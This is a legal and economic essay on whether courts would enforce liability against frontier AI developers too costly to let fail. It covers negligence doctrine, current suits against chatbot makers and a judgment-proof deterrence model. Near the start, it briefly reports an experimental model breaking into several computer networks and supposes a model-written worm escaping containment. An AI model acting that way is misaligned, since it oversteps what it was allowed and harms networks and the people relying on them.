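# Will courts enforce liability against frontier AI developers whose collapse would be costly?

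## The question and how liability works in court

Liability is legal responsibility for harm. In the United States, people injured by a company can sue it, and if they win, a court can order the company to pay or to change what it does. The same rules apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Liability matters for AI safety because a developer that expects to pay for the damage its models do has a financial reason to test them, safeguard them or hold them back. This incentive depends on the developer expecting to pay, but judges, prosecutors and governments may be reluctant to collect a sum or grant an order that would close a company on which much of the economy depends.

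A hypothetical case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) shows the difficulty. A company's staff prompt a new model to write a computer worm to test what it can do. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Something similar has since happened. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks, including that of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

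Suppose such a worm does a trillion dollars of damage, its developer is worth half that, and hospitals, banks and software firms depend on the developer's models. If the victims sue and prove their case, the judge can enter a judgment the company cannot pay and leave its creditors to break it up. The judge can also order the company to withdraw the model, which may destroy the company too. Either outcome would hurt many customers who did nothing wrong, and a judge who foresees this has a motive to rule more narrowly.

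### The basic terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Most tort claims over accidents allege negligence, meaning that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm regardless of how much care it took. Strict liability covers a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and some claims over defective products.

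A plaintiff who wins usually receives compensatory damages, which are money to make up for the harm. If the defendant behaved outrageously, which includes reckless indifference to other people's safety, the jury may add punitive damages to punish and deter. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

Liability is meant to compensate victims and deter harm, and the prospect of a company's collapse undermines both. After an accident, the company may run out of money before every victim is compensated. Deterrence weakens years earlier, when the developer decides how much to spend on testing and knows that it cannot lose more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues count this among the main limits of tort law as a way to govern AI, since damages cannot push a company to avoid harms larger than its own worth. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when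 it cannot pay the damages it owes. If courts would take much less than everything the company owns, liability deters even less.

### Why no new statute is needed

People can already sue AI developers under tort law, without a new act of Congress. State judges made most of tort law, which imposes on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. An AI developer that breaches that duty owes damages, just as a trucking firm would. Legislatures can change the rules, and some have. A 2025 California law, for example, bars defendants from arguing that they owe nothing because an AI system acted autonomously.

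It is less clear which rules apply beyond negligence. Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Products liability, the law on defective goods, covers AI models only if courts class them as products, and no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 article, has since argued in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence should be the main rule for AI. He notes that a developer can cause harm by running a dangerous model only inside the company, letting thieves steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), or publishing the weights for anyone to download. A negligence claim can cover carelessness in all of these cases, whereas products liability mostly depends on a commercial sale.

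Benefits to outsiders also matter in choosing between strict liability and negligence. A model that finds flaws in software helps people who repair systems as well as people who attack them. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every attack the model aids and earns nothing for the attacks it helps prevent, so the developer may withhold a useful model. Under negligence, jurors can weigh the model's benefits against its harms.

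Ramakrishnan adds that under strict liability, a developer that one accident would bankrupt has nothing more to lose from an accident five times as large. Under negligence, extra precautions might save the company by persuading the jury that it took reasonable care. This incentive depends on the jury's ability to notice the extra care, but with the whole company at stake, even a small chance of that gives the developer some reason to take precautions.

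Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for frontier AI, objects that negligence depends only on whether the defendant skipped a reasonable precaution, so a claim would fail if no known precaution would have prevented what the model did. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless, and points to *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That seems right as doctrine, but jurors might not call a release careless when every competitor is releasing something similar, since courts give industry custom a lot of weight in deciding what care is reasonable.

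Ramakrishnan also concedes that negligence law seldom gives a remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover such cases and let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing only that a model plainly malfunctioned.

Ramakrishnan counts it as a virtue of negligence that judges have familiar ways to end a case early, and thinks they should perhaps use them often where liability would suppress widely useful models. Negligence is the rule most likely to govern frontier AI, and it also gives a judge worried about a developer's collapse the most respectable way to reject a claim.

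### The suits that developers face now

The cases that have drawn the most attention concern deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, its two founders and Google in October 2024 over her teenage son's suicide. Her lawyers call it the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company. In 2025 the federal trial judge refused to dismiss it, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases.

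*Raine v. OpenAI* followed in August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, brought claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

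Similar suits have multiplied, and plaintiffs' lawyers said at a July 2026 hearing that about two dozen cases could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). One group of suits, in state and federal court, concerns the ChatGPT conversations of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In Florida, victims' relatives have sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

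State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have taken a different route by suing OpenAI mainly for deception. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed on a single day in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main claim is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which brings the July break-in before a court. Texas has also sued OpenAI, under state consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

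Copyright owners are another large group of plaintiffs. They object to developers training models on their books and articles, and one of their cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, has already settled for $1.5 billion.

### A civil suit, stage by stage

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts, the legal claims and the remedy the plaintiff wants. Fear of a collapse can affect which remedy the plaintiff requests. An attorney general whose state's employers rely on a developer may seek money and promises from the developer rather than an order shutting it down. Private plaintiffs have a simpler reason for restraint, since they would probably collect less from a company that had collapsed.

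Once many similar complaints are on file, a court may group them, which delays them. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits and paused them all until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raine family opposed it. Courts routinely group mass claims, and nothing suggests that the judge acted out of concern for OpenAI. Still, delay is the mildest way for a judge to avoid a ruling that could ruin a company.

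The defendant usually then files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every alleged fact were true. A judge decides the motion without a jury, often by asking whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any duty of care. OpenAI has made this argument over the Florida State shooting, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

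Judges have more room to weigh the consequences of liability at the motion to dismiss than at any other stage before a verdict. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because they find "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or bad for society. California courts explicitly consider the consequences for the community when deciding whether a duty exists. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts brought against Meta, Google and other social media companies over children's mental health. The *Garcia* ruling favored the plaintiff, but it is weak evidence about how courts will treat a catastrophe, because the case concerned one death and the judge had no reason to think a verdict would bring down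 anything the public depended on.

If a few plaintiffs want to sue for everyone with the same claim, the judge must next decide whether to allow it, a ruling called class certification. A mother and her two children have asked for certification in a federal suit over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Certification can turn a claim worth thousands of dollars into one worth billions, so a judge who fears the total can refuse it. Each person must then sue alone, and most people with small claims never do.

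At trial the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Causation may be hard to prove, since the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used a model, or which one. Fear of the company's collapse has little chance to influence a jury's verdict on fault, because jurors generally hear about the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's injury, while judges keep out arguments about what a verdict would do to the defendant's customers.

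That changes when the court turns to remedies. A judge who thinks a damages award is excessive can offer the plaintiff a choice between a smaller sum and a new trial, and punitive damages are the easiest part to cut. The judge also decides whether to grant an injunction, weighing the public interest, which may include the interests of users who would lose the service. The hypothetical judge in the worm case could find the developer liable, call its conduct reckless, and still decline to order the model's withdrawal.

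The loser can appeal, and a higher court can narrow the duty, shrink the award or lift the injunction. Ordinarily, a company that wants to delay collection during the appeal must post a bond for the amount it owes. No insurer would issue a bond for a judgment that is more than the company is worth. Many state legislatures have therefore capped the bond, an early example of government intervening to keep a defendant in business while it contests a debt.

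Most suits never get this far, because most viable tort claims end in a private settlement, which either side can propose at any stage. Fear of collapse has much of its effect in these negotiations, where nobody has to admit to it. Each side values the case by what it expects the court to do, so if both expect a judge to balk at a ruinous award, the plaintiffs accept less without a judge ever having to decide. A settlement can still be large when the defendant can afford it, as Meta could. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the October suits against OpenAI followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion over children's safety.

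The last stage is collection. A judgment makes the plaintiff a creditor, who can ask a court to seize the company's assets if it does not pay. The company can respond by filing for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets it keep operating while a court restructures its debts. Victims then compete with lenders and suppliers for the available assets. A legislature can also cap what the company owes or pay part of it from public funds.

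### Two expectations

People who think about a very large AI judgment tend to expect one of two outcomes. One is that courts will hold back from imposing full liability. They could do so without saying that a developer is too important to punish, because almost every stage of a case offers an ordinary legal ground for reducing what the developer owes. Several modest reductions in a row can leave the developer paying very little for a trillion-dollar harm. On this view, developers can foresee that outcome, so liability will deter them least where the danger is greatest.

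The other expectation is that courts will enforce the law against indispensable companies, as they have before. Bankruptcy can wipe out a company's shareholders while its service keeps running, so a judge can hold the company liable without destroying it. In that case, a developer's owners and managers would have good reason to fear liability, even though its customers would not.

The two views predict different outcomes in past cases where a bank, a utility or a manufacturer owed more than it could pay without hurting the public. If courts are reluctant to enforce liability, leniency should appear early and in the legal decisions themselves, with claims dismissed, charges dropped and orders refused. If they do enforce it, findings of fault should stand, and any leniency should come late, in the terms and timing of payment.

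## What the failure of a frontier AI developer would cost

Both expectations assume that a frontier AI developer's collapse would be costly. It certainly would be for the owners, but a judge weighing a ruinous judgment has more reason to worry about the companies that build and finance data centers, the customers and governments that rely on the models, and the country, if the failure helped China catch up. Some of these losses would be much smaller than the sums in the news suggest.

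### Owners

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion. On the first day of trading its value briefly passed $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private. It bought back employees' shares over the summer at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?*

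A judgment that closed either company would wipe out most of that value, but this is a poor reason to withhold the judgment, since shareholders gain when a risky model sells well. Still, the shareholders are becoming a more sympathetic group. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds and 401(k) plans, the workplace retirement accounts of many Americans, could soon hold Anthropic shares. Courts can ignore who holds the shares more easily than legislatures can.

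Only a very large judgment could close either company. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Its revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, and it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, and its operating loss was $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and should now have more than $200 billion. The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement is less than 1% of that. But if Anthropic were liable for a computer worm that caused a trillion dollars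 in damage, its cash would not cover the damages. Insurance would help little, since *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

### Suppliers and their lenders

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised suppliers far more than they hold in cash. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts for computing power at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle. Anthropic must pay about $442 billion of its total whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. If Anthropic became insolvent, its suppliers' claims for broken contracts could greatly reduce the share left for victims of an accident it had caused.

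The totals overstate what suppliers would lose. A Bernstein analyst estimates that OpenAI's payments fall due gradually as data centers open, under contracts that mostly run five to eight years (reported in 杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). A supplier whose customer fails early loses the expected revenue but avoids the cost of data centers it has not yet built.

The Bernstein analyst sees limited near-term risk for the big cloud companies and more for specialist suppliers that depend on expensive borrowing. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares AI developers' largest commitments with the suppliers' annual revenue. The commitment to Oracle is 9.9 times Oracle's annual revenue, and the commitment to Nscale, a young data-center company, is 3,133 times Nscale's.

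The share prices of AI-related companies already move together. On October 8, after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion investors had assumed, the data-center company CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle 6% and Nvidia 3%. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, described how trouble at OpenAI could go further and cause a credit crisis. Lenders have accepted Nvidia chips as collateral for billions of dollars in loans. If OpenAI stumbled, its rivals would feel less pressure to buy chips, chip prices would fall, and the collateral would be worth less than lenders had counted on. Singh thought that perhaps half of the AI investment then lifting US growth might stop.

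### Is this 2008 again?

That chain of events resembles the 2008 financial crisis, and Abeyta (2026) likens OpenAI to Bear Stearns, the investment bank that ran out of cash in March 2008. The usual examples from that crisis are Lehman Brothers and AIG. Lehman went bankrupt that September with more than $600 billion in debts. A large money market fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay its own investors in full, and short-term lending seized up. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed huge amounts of debt for banks around the world and could not meet their demands for collateral.

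AI developers are funded differently from banks. Lehman Brothers borrowed much of its money overnight, so its lenders could stop funding it within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money by selling shares, and shareholders cannot demand it back. Banks also hold people's savings, whereas ChatGPT users would lose a service if it closed and could look for another.

The likeness is strongest for data-center companies that borrow heavily against chips, and a court that closed OpenAI could cause some of them to fail. Even so, the technology crash that began in 2000 is probably the better guide. It destroyed trillions of dollars in share value, but the recession that followed was mild.

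A developer's failure would be harder to manage than a bank's in one respect. Regulators have special powers to take over a failing bank and keep its essential business going, but no agency can do that for an AI company.

### Customers and the ease of switching

Judges have the most reason to sympathize with customers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. Those companies spend less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic, but that share is a poor measure of dependence. A hospital also spends little of its budget on electricity, yet it depends on it.

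Customers' losses would depend mostly on how many close rivals remain. If four developers each served a quarter of demand and one failed, each of the others would have to grow by a third to take in its users. If two developers split demand equally, the survivor would have to double. If the failed developer had the only model good enough for the work, its customers would have to go without.

The market in late 2026 is closer to four developers than to two. Forlini reports that Google's latest model has been gaining market share since its release in November, while OpenAI's revenue stalled after its own latest model was poorly received. Amazon has released an open model, which customers can run themselves and could keep using even if its developer closed.

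Switching developers also seems fairly easy, at least in principle. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment, according to Fried. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers can also buy other developers' models. Even the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic after US officials called the company a supply-chain risk, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. This strongly suggests that the Pentagon did not consider Anthropic's models irreplaceable.

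Rivals may not have enough computing capacity to take on all of a failed developer's users, though. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that when Anthropic runs short of capacity, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere. If OpenAI failed, another company could eventually serve its users from the same data centers, but someone would first have to renegotiate the leases. Businesses that had built their systems around one model would also need to test its replacement. A sudden closure might therefore disrupt users for weeks or months even if there were several good rivals, which is a reason to keep a bankrupt developer running while a court reorganizes it.

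A bigger problem is that OpenAI's rivals might be in trouble at the same time. If an appeals court held that releasing a certain kind of agent was careless, every developer that had released one would be exposed to liability. Investors would value them all less, and some developers might withdraw products just when OpenAI's customers needed alternatives. A judge can reduce this risk by basing the decision on something the company did wrong that competitors can avoid, such as ignoring its own test results.

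### Developers with other businesses

The fear of collapse mostly concerns companies whose only business is AI. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of more than $130 billion in 2025, mainly from advertising, and Meta made about $60 billion. Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety was less than a third of one year's profit. A judgment large enough to close OpenAI might cost Alphabet a year's profit and would barely affect its customers.

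A judge therefore has little excuse to be lenient toward Google or Meta. Being lenient only toward OpenAI or Anthropic would be odd, because a company with less money behind it would owe less for the same harm.

### What would survive, and the danger to safety

A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, which any buyer with enough chips can still run after the company fails. Staff can move to competitors. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues similarly in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that computing capacity and talent are easy to put to other uses, whereas a closed car plant loses most of its value.

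This answers much of the worry about China. The United States would keep the researchers, the chips and the weights as long as American companies took them over. It could lose time, though, if frightened investors stopped paying for new data centers. Leicht thinks this is likely, since OpenAI has become nearly synonymous with the industry and it is hard to see how the other companies would survive its failure intact.

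Selling a failed developer's model weights could be dangerous. In a liquidation, the seller is supposed to get the best price for creditors, and the highest bidder may have weak security or no interest in safeguards. The federal government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but that power does not cover American buyers.

Safeguards also need people to run them. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. Catching them is continuous work, and a company short of cash could cut the team that does it. Anthropic also told investors that employees might leave if they felt it was not living up to its safety values. Safety staff could easily find work elsewhere, so they might be among the first to leave. A court that closed a developer over a dangerous model could therefore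 leave the model with an owner that runs weaker safeguards. Conditions on any sale of the weights would reduce this risk and do much less harm than excusing the developer from liability.

### The backstop debate

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company's spending on computing. She soon said OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier developers and, if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also denied wanting a guarantee and wrote that the company should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix.

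Altman's statement that the economy would be fine without OpenAI would be especially useful to a plaintiff because it came from the company itself. But the statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI's failure would actually cost, since a company trying to close a funding round has a strong reason to play down the chance of its own failure.

Debate over a rescue has grown in 2026, mostly among opponents. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis's *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (2026) urged Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry. Their organization, the Revolving Door Project, repeated the demand in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) in November, after Democrats had won the midterm elections. According to The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, OpenAI has asked the White House for tax credits and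 loans and offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. A stake would matter for liability even without a rescue, because the government would lose money whenever a court ruled against the company.

Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. Governments rescue companies for the jobs they provide or their strategic value, as with the carmakers in 2008 and 2009 and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, most of them in California, and the public dislikes AI. Leicht adds that if AI companies ran out of money because too few customers paid, their claim to be indispensable would be hard to believe.

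That last point is sound if a bubble bursts, but much weaker if a lawsuit ruins the company. A company ruined by a judgment could still have strong demand and customers urging Congress to save it. Congress could do so without spending anything by limiting what the victims may collect, which Sacks's promise of no bailout does not rule out.

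## How a limit on what courts will collect changes a developer's incentives

A developer that expects courts to hold back has less reason to spend on safety. How much less depends on a few numbers.

### What a developer expects to pay

Suppose a developer cares only about money. Before it releases a model, it can estimate its legal exposure like this:

Expected payment = p × q × min(H, W, C)

Here p is the chance that the model causes a disaster, and q is the chance that a court then holds the developer liable. The last term is the smallest of three amounts: the harm, H; what the developer could pay, including insurance, W; and the enforcement ceiling, C, which is the most that courts and governments would collect in practice. If a developer does $200 billion of harm and could pay $5 billion, but the enforcement ceiling is $800 million, it can expect to pay $800 million if held liable.

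A precaution is worth buying if it cuts the developer's expected payment by more than it costs. If a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, it is worth buying only if the developer stands to lose more than $1 billion in a disaster. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the threshold would be $2 billion.

Courts can weaken the incentive by lowering q, as when a judge rules that the developer owed the victims no duty, or by lowering C, as when a judge trims the award. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize economists for treating escaping liability and being unable to pay as the same problem. The difference matters because higher damages can make up for a low q but not for a low C. If half of all victims cannot prove their cases, doubling the damages for the other half restores the incentive.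 But doubling an award that already exceeds the ceiling does not increase what the developer pays.

### Companies that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed the case in which W is the smallest of the three amounts. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on running it safely.

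Shavell writes x for the cost of care and p(x) for the risk of harm that remains. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)H, where H is the size of the harm. A company that can lose only W will minimise x + p(x)W instead. Because W is smaller than H, each dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little on care.

Such a company also has little reason to insure itself. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that someone else would otherwise have borne. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

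Large companies can run out of money too. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists federal pollution claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the Environmental Protection Agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

### Courts that stop short

If C is smaller than W, the developer bases its decisions on C instead of W and spends even less on safety. A company limited only by its wealth becomes easier to deter as it grows, because it has more to lose. Under a ceiling, raising another $100 billion increases W but not C, so growth no longer strengthens deterrence. It might even lower C, if the company uses the money to get more hospitals and banks to depend on its models.

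Some of the usual remedies become less effective. Shavell considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may do something risky, but this helps only if courts are willing to take those assets. Compulsory insurance is more promising because a payment by an insurer does not threaten to put the developer out of business.

How far C falls below W depends on what the courts are trying to protect. If they want only to keep the service running, they could take all of a developer's spare cash, and the owners could lose their shares in a bankruptcy. For Anthropic, that would mean a ceiling of about $200 billion, which would still be a strong deterrent. A settlement of a few billion dollars, reached because both sides expected the judge to resist a larger award, would deter it much less.

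### A worked example

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. If the developer does nothing, the risk is 2%. It can instead spend $10 million on a safety regime that cuts the risk to 1%, $50 million on one that cuts it to 0.5%, or $200 million on one that cuts it to 0.1%.

The last three columns show the cost of each regime plus the developer's expected payment under it, for three amounts at stake. They assume strict liability and that the victims always win.

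| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | $200 billion at stake | $5 billion at stake | $0.8 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $16 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $18 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $54 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $201 million |

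If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the comprehensive regime. Even the last step up, from advanced to comprehensive, would save $800 million in expected payments and would cost $150 million.

With $5 billion at stake, the developer stops at the basic regime, which costs $10 million and cuts its expected payments by $50 million. The advanced regime would cut them by another $25 million but cost another $40 million.

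If courts will collect at most $0.8 billion, the developer buys none of the regimes, because even the basic one costs $10 million and would reduce its expected liability by only $8 million. It has as much money as before but expects courts to collect less of it. A developer buys the basic regime if it has more than $1 billion at stake, the advanced regime above $8 billion and the comprehensive regime above $37.5 billion.

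A low ceiling also makes a developer too willing to release a model. Even with the comprehensive regime, the model costs society $400 million in precautions and expected harm, so a developer should release it only if its benefits exceed that amount. A developer with $5 billion at stake will release the model if it expects to earn more than $60 million. With the ceiling at $0.8 billion, $16 million is enough, and because the developer then takes no precautions, the expected harm is $4 billion. Benefits to people other than the developer could narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it.

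Beyond some point, having more money at stake no longer makes a developer more careful. In the example, that point is $37.5 billion, when the developer is already taking the best precautions available. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) suggests that making real developers liable for much more than about $200 billion would reduce how much they do without making them more careful. It gives no evidence for this figure, which looks too low if delaying a release counts as care. Suppose that holding a model back for more testing costs $2 billion in lost sales and cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points. The delay makes financial sense only for a developer with more than $500 billion at stake, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined cash.

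### Does negligence work better near insolvency?

Under a negligence rule, if courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer with $5 billion can spend $50 million on that regime and have no liability. The basic regime would cost it $10 million plus an expected $50 million in liability. So it buys the advanced regime, and the risk falls to 0.5%, whereas under strict liability it would have stayed at 1%.

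This is an instance of a result Shavell proved. Under negligence, a company takes efficient care once its assets reach a certain level, which is below the harm it could do. At that level, strict liability would lead it to take less care. Ramakrishnan relies on this result and adds that, under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell managers that following best practice may save the company from insolvency, an argument the lawyer cannot make under strict liability.

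A limit on what courts will collect can remove the advantage. The developer prefers the advanced regime only if it has more than $4 billion to lose, because $50 million must be less than $10 million plus 1% of the amount at stake. Under either rule, it buys the basic regime if courts would collect only $3 billion, and nothing if they would collect only $0.8 billion.

The advantage also depends on how much care the courts demand. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime too. On the example's figures, that incentive is too weak, because the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions. An economist would call this regime reasonable care, because it has the lowest combined cost of precautions and expected harm. If the courts required it, the developer with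 $5 billion would buy the basic regime instead, so for a developer this close to insolvency, the stricter standard produces less safety than the looser one. Only a developer with more than $30 billion at stake would meet the stricter standard.

The example has so far assumed that juries always recognise reasonable care and always punish the lack of it. If juries sometimes blamed a developer that had adopted the advanced regime, that regime would be worth its cost only if they cleared the developer more than 60% of the time. If juries instead excused the basic regime more than 20% of the time, the developer would settle for the basic regime.

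Both kinds of error seem plausible. After a disaster that cost $200 billion, jurors may find it hard to believe that anyone was careful. They would also have to compare testing methods that few people outside the industry understand.

Ramakrishnan answers that even slightly better odds of escaping liability are a strong incentive. But those odds matter only if the disaster happens. If the chance of disaster is 0.5% and the developer has $5 billion at stake, a ten-percentage-point better chance of winning at trial is worth $2.5 million. With $200 billion at stake, it is worth $100 million. The argument is therefore much stronger for today's largest developers than for the $5 billion developer in the example, as long as they expect courts to collect on that scale.

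Another objection is that Shavell's model assumes care costs effort, not money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. One reason is that victims cannot collect money already spent on safety, so a company that goes bankrupt has in effect made them pay for its precautions. For rare disasters, this saves the company little in expectation. At a 1% risk, it takes $100,000 off the expected cost of the $10 million regime, and none of the developer's choices change.

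Even if juries never made mistakes, negligence liability would let a developer that meets the standard of care ignore the remaining risk. With the advanced regime in place, the expected harm is still $1 billion, but the developer has no financial reason to consider whether releasing the model is worth that harm.

### Why the threat may not be credible

Developers would have a stronger incentive to avoid disasters if courts were known to collect everything they owed. But collecting everything is a good policy before a disaster and an unattractive one afterwards, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it in 1977 with a government that discourages building on a flood plain by saying it will not put up flood defences. Once enough people live there, the government will protect them, so people who foresee this will build there anyway.

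The worked example has the same structure. Suppose that closing the developer would cost its customers $3 billion. Under strict liability, a believable threat to take the whole $5 billion makes the developer buy the basic regime, which lowers the risk from 2% to 1% and the expected harm by $2 billion. The remaining 1% chance of having to close the company has an expected cost of $30 million, far less than the reduction in expected harm. After a disaster, however, closing the company would certainly cost customers $3 billion and could not undo the harm. A judge may therefore think it sensible to let the developer off with $0.8 billion, and a developer that predicts this will buy no precautions.

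Courts are better than governments at carrying out threats of this kind. A plaintiff who has won damages has a right to them, and a judge has no general power to cancel a debt because paying it would hurt the debtor's customers. Appeals courts also write rules for future cases, so they have a reason to consider how a ruling will affect the next developer. That reason is weaker here than in car accident cases, because there are few frontier developers and a judge may expect never to see another such disaster. Judges have more freedom over duties, class certification and injunctions than over unpaid debts, so developers have more reason to hope for leniency on those issues.

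Legislatures have even more freedom than courts to change what a company owes, and many of their voters use its products. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting a government bailout or subsidy.

### Reputation, managers and doubt

Developers can lose more than courts take. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the bad publicity from a lawsuit more than the damages. In the example, if the disaster also drove away customers worth a little over $200 million, the developer would have more than $1 billion to lose despite the $0.8 billion ceiling, and would buy the basic regime. Under strict liability, it would buy the advanced regime only if the lost business were worth more than $7.2 billion.

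But a good reputation did not make DuPont careful. For decades the company released PFOA, a toxic chemical used in making Teflon. In 1984 its executives learned that the chemical had reached the water supplies of nearby communities. They could have stopped using it or paid for relatively cheap measures to reduce the pollution, but they did neither and doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied thousands of internal documents to find out why DuPont chose to pollute. They calculate that even if the executives had foreseen a $1 billion penalty, polluting could still have been the profitable choice, as long as they put the chance of paying below 19%. One reason is that DuPont did not start paying significant sums until 2017, and $1 billion paid then was worth only $100 million in 1984.

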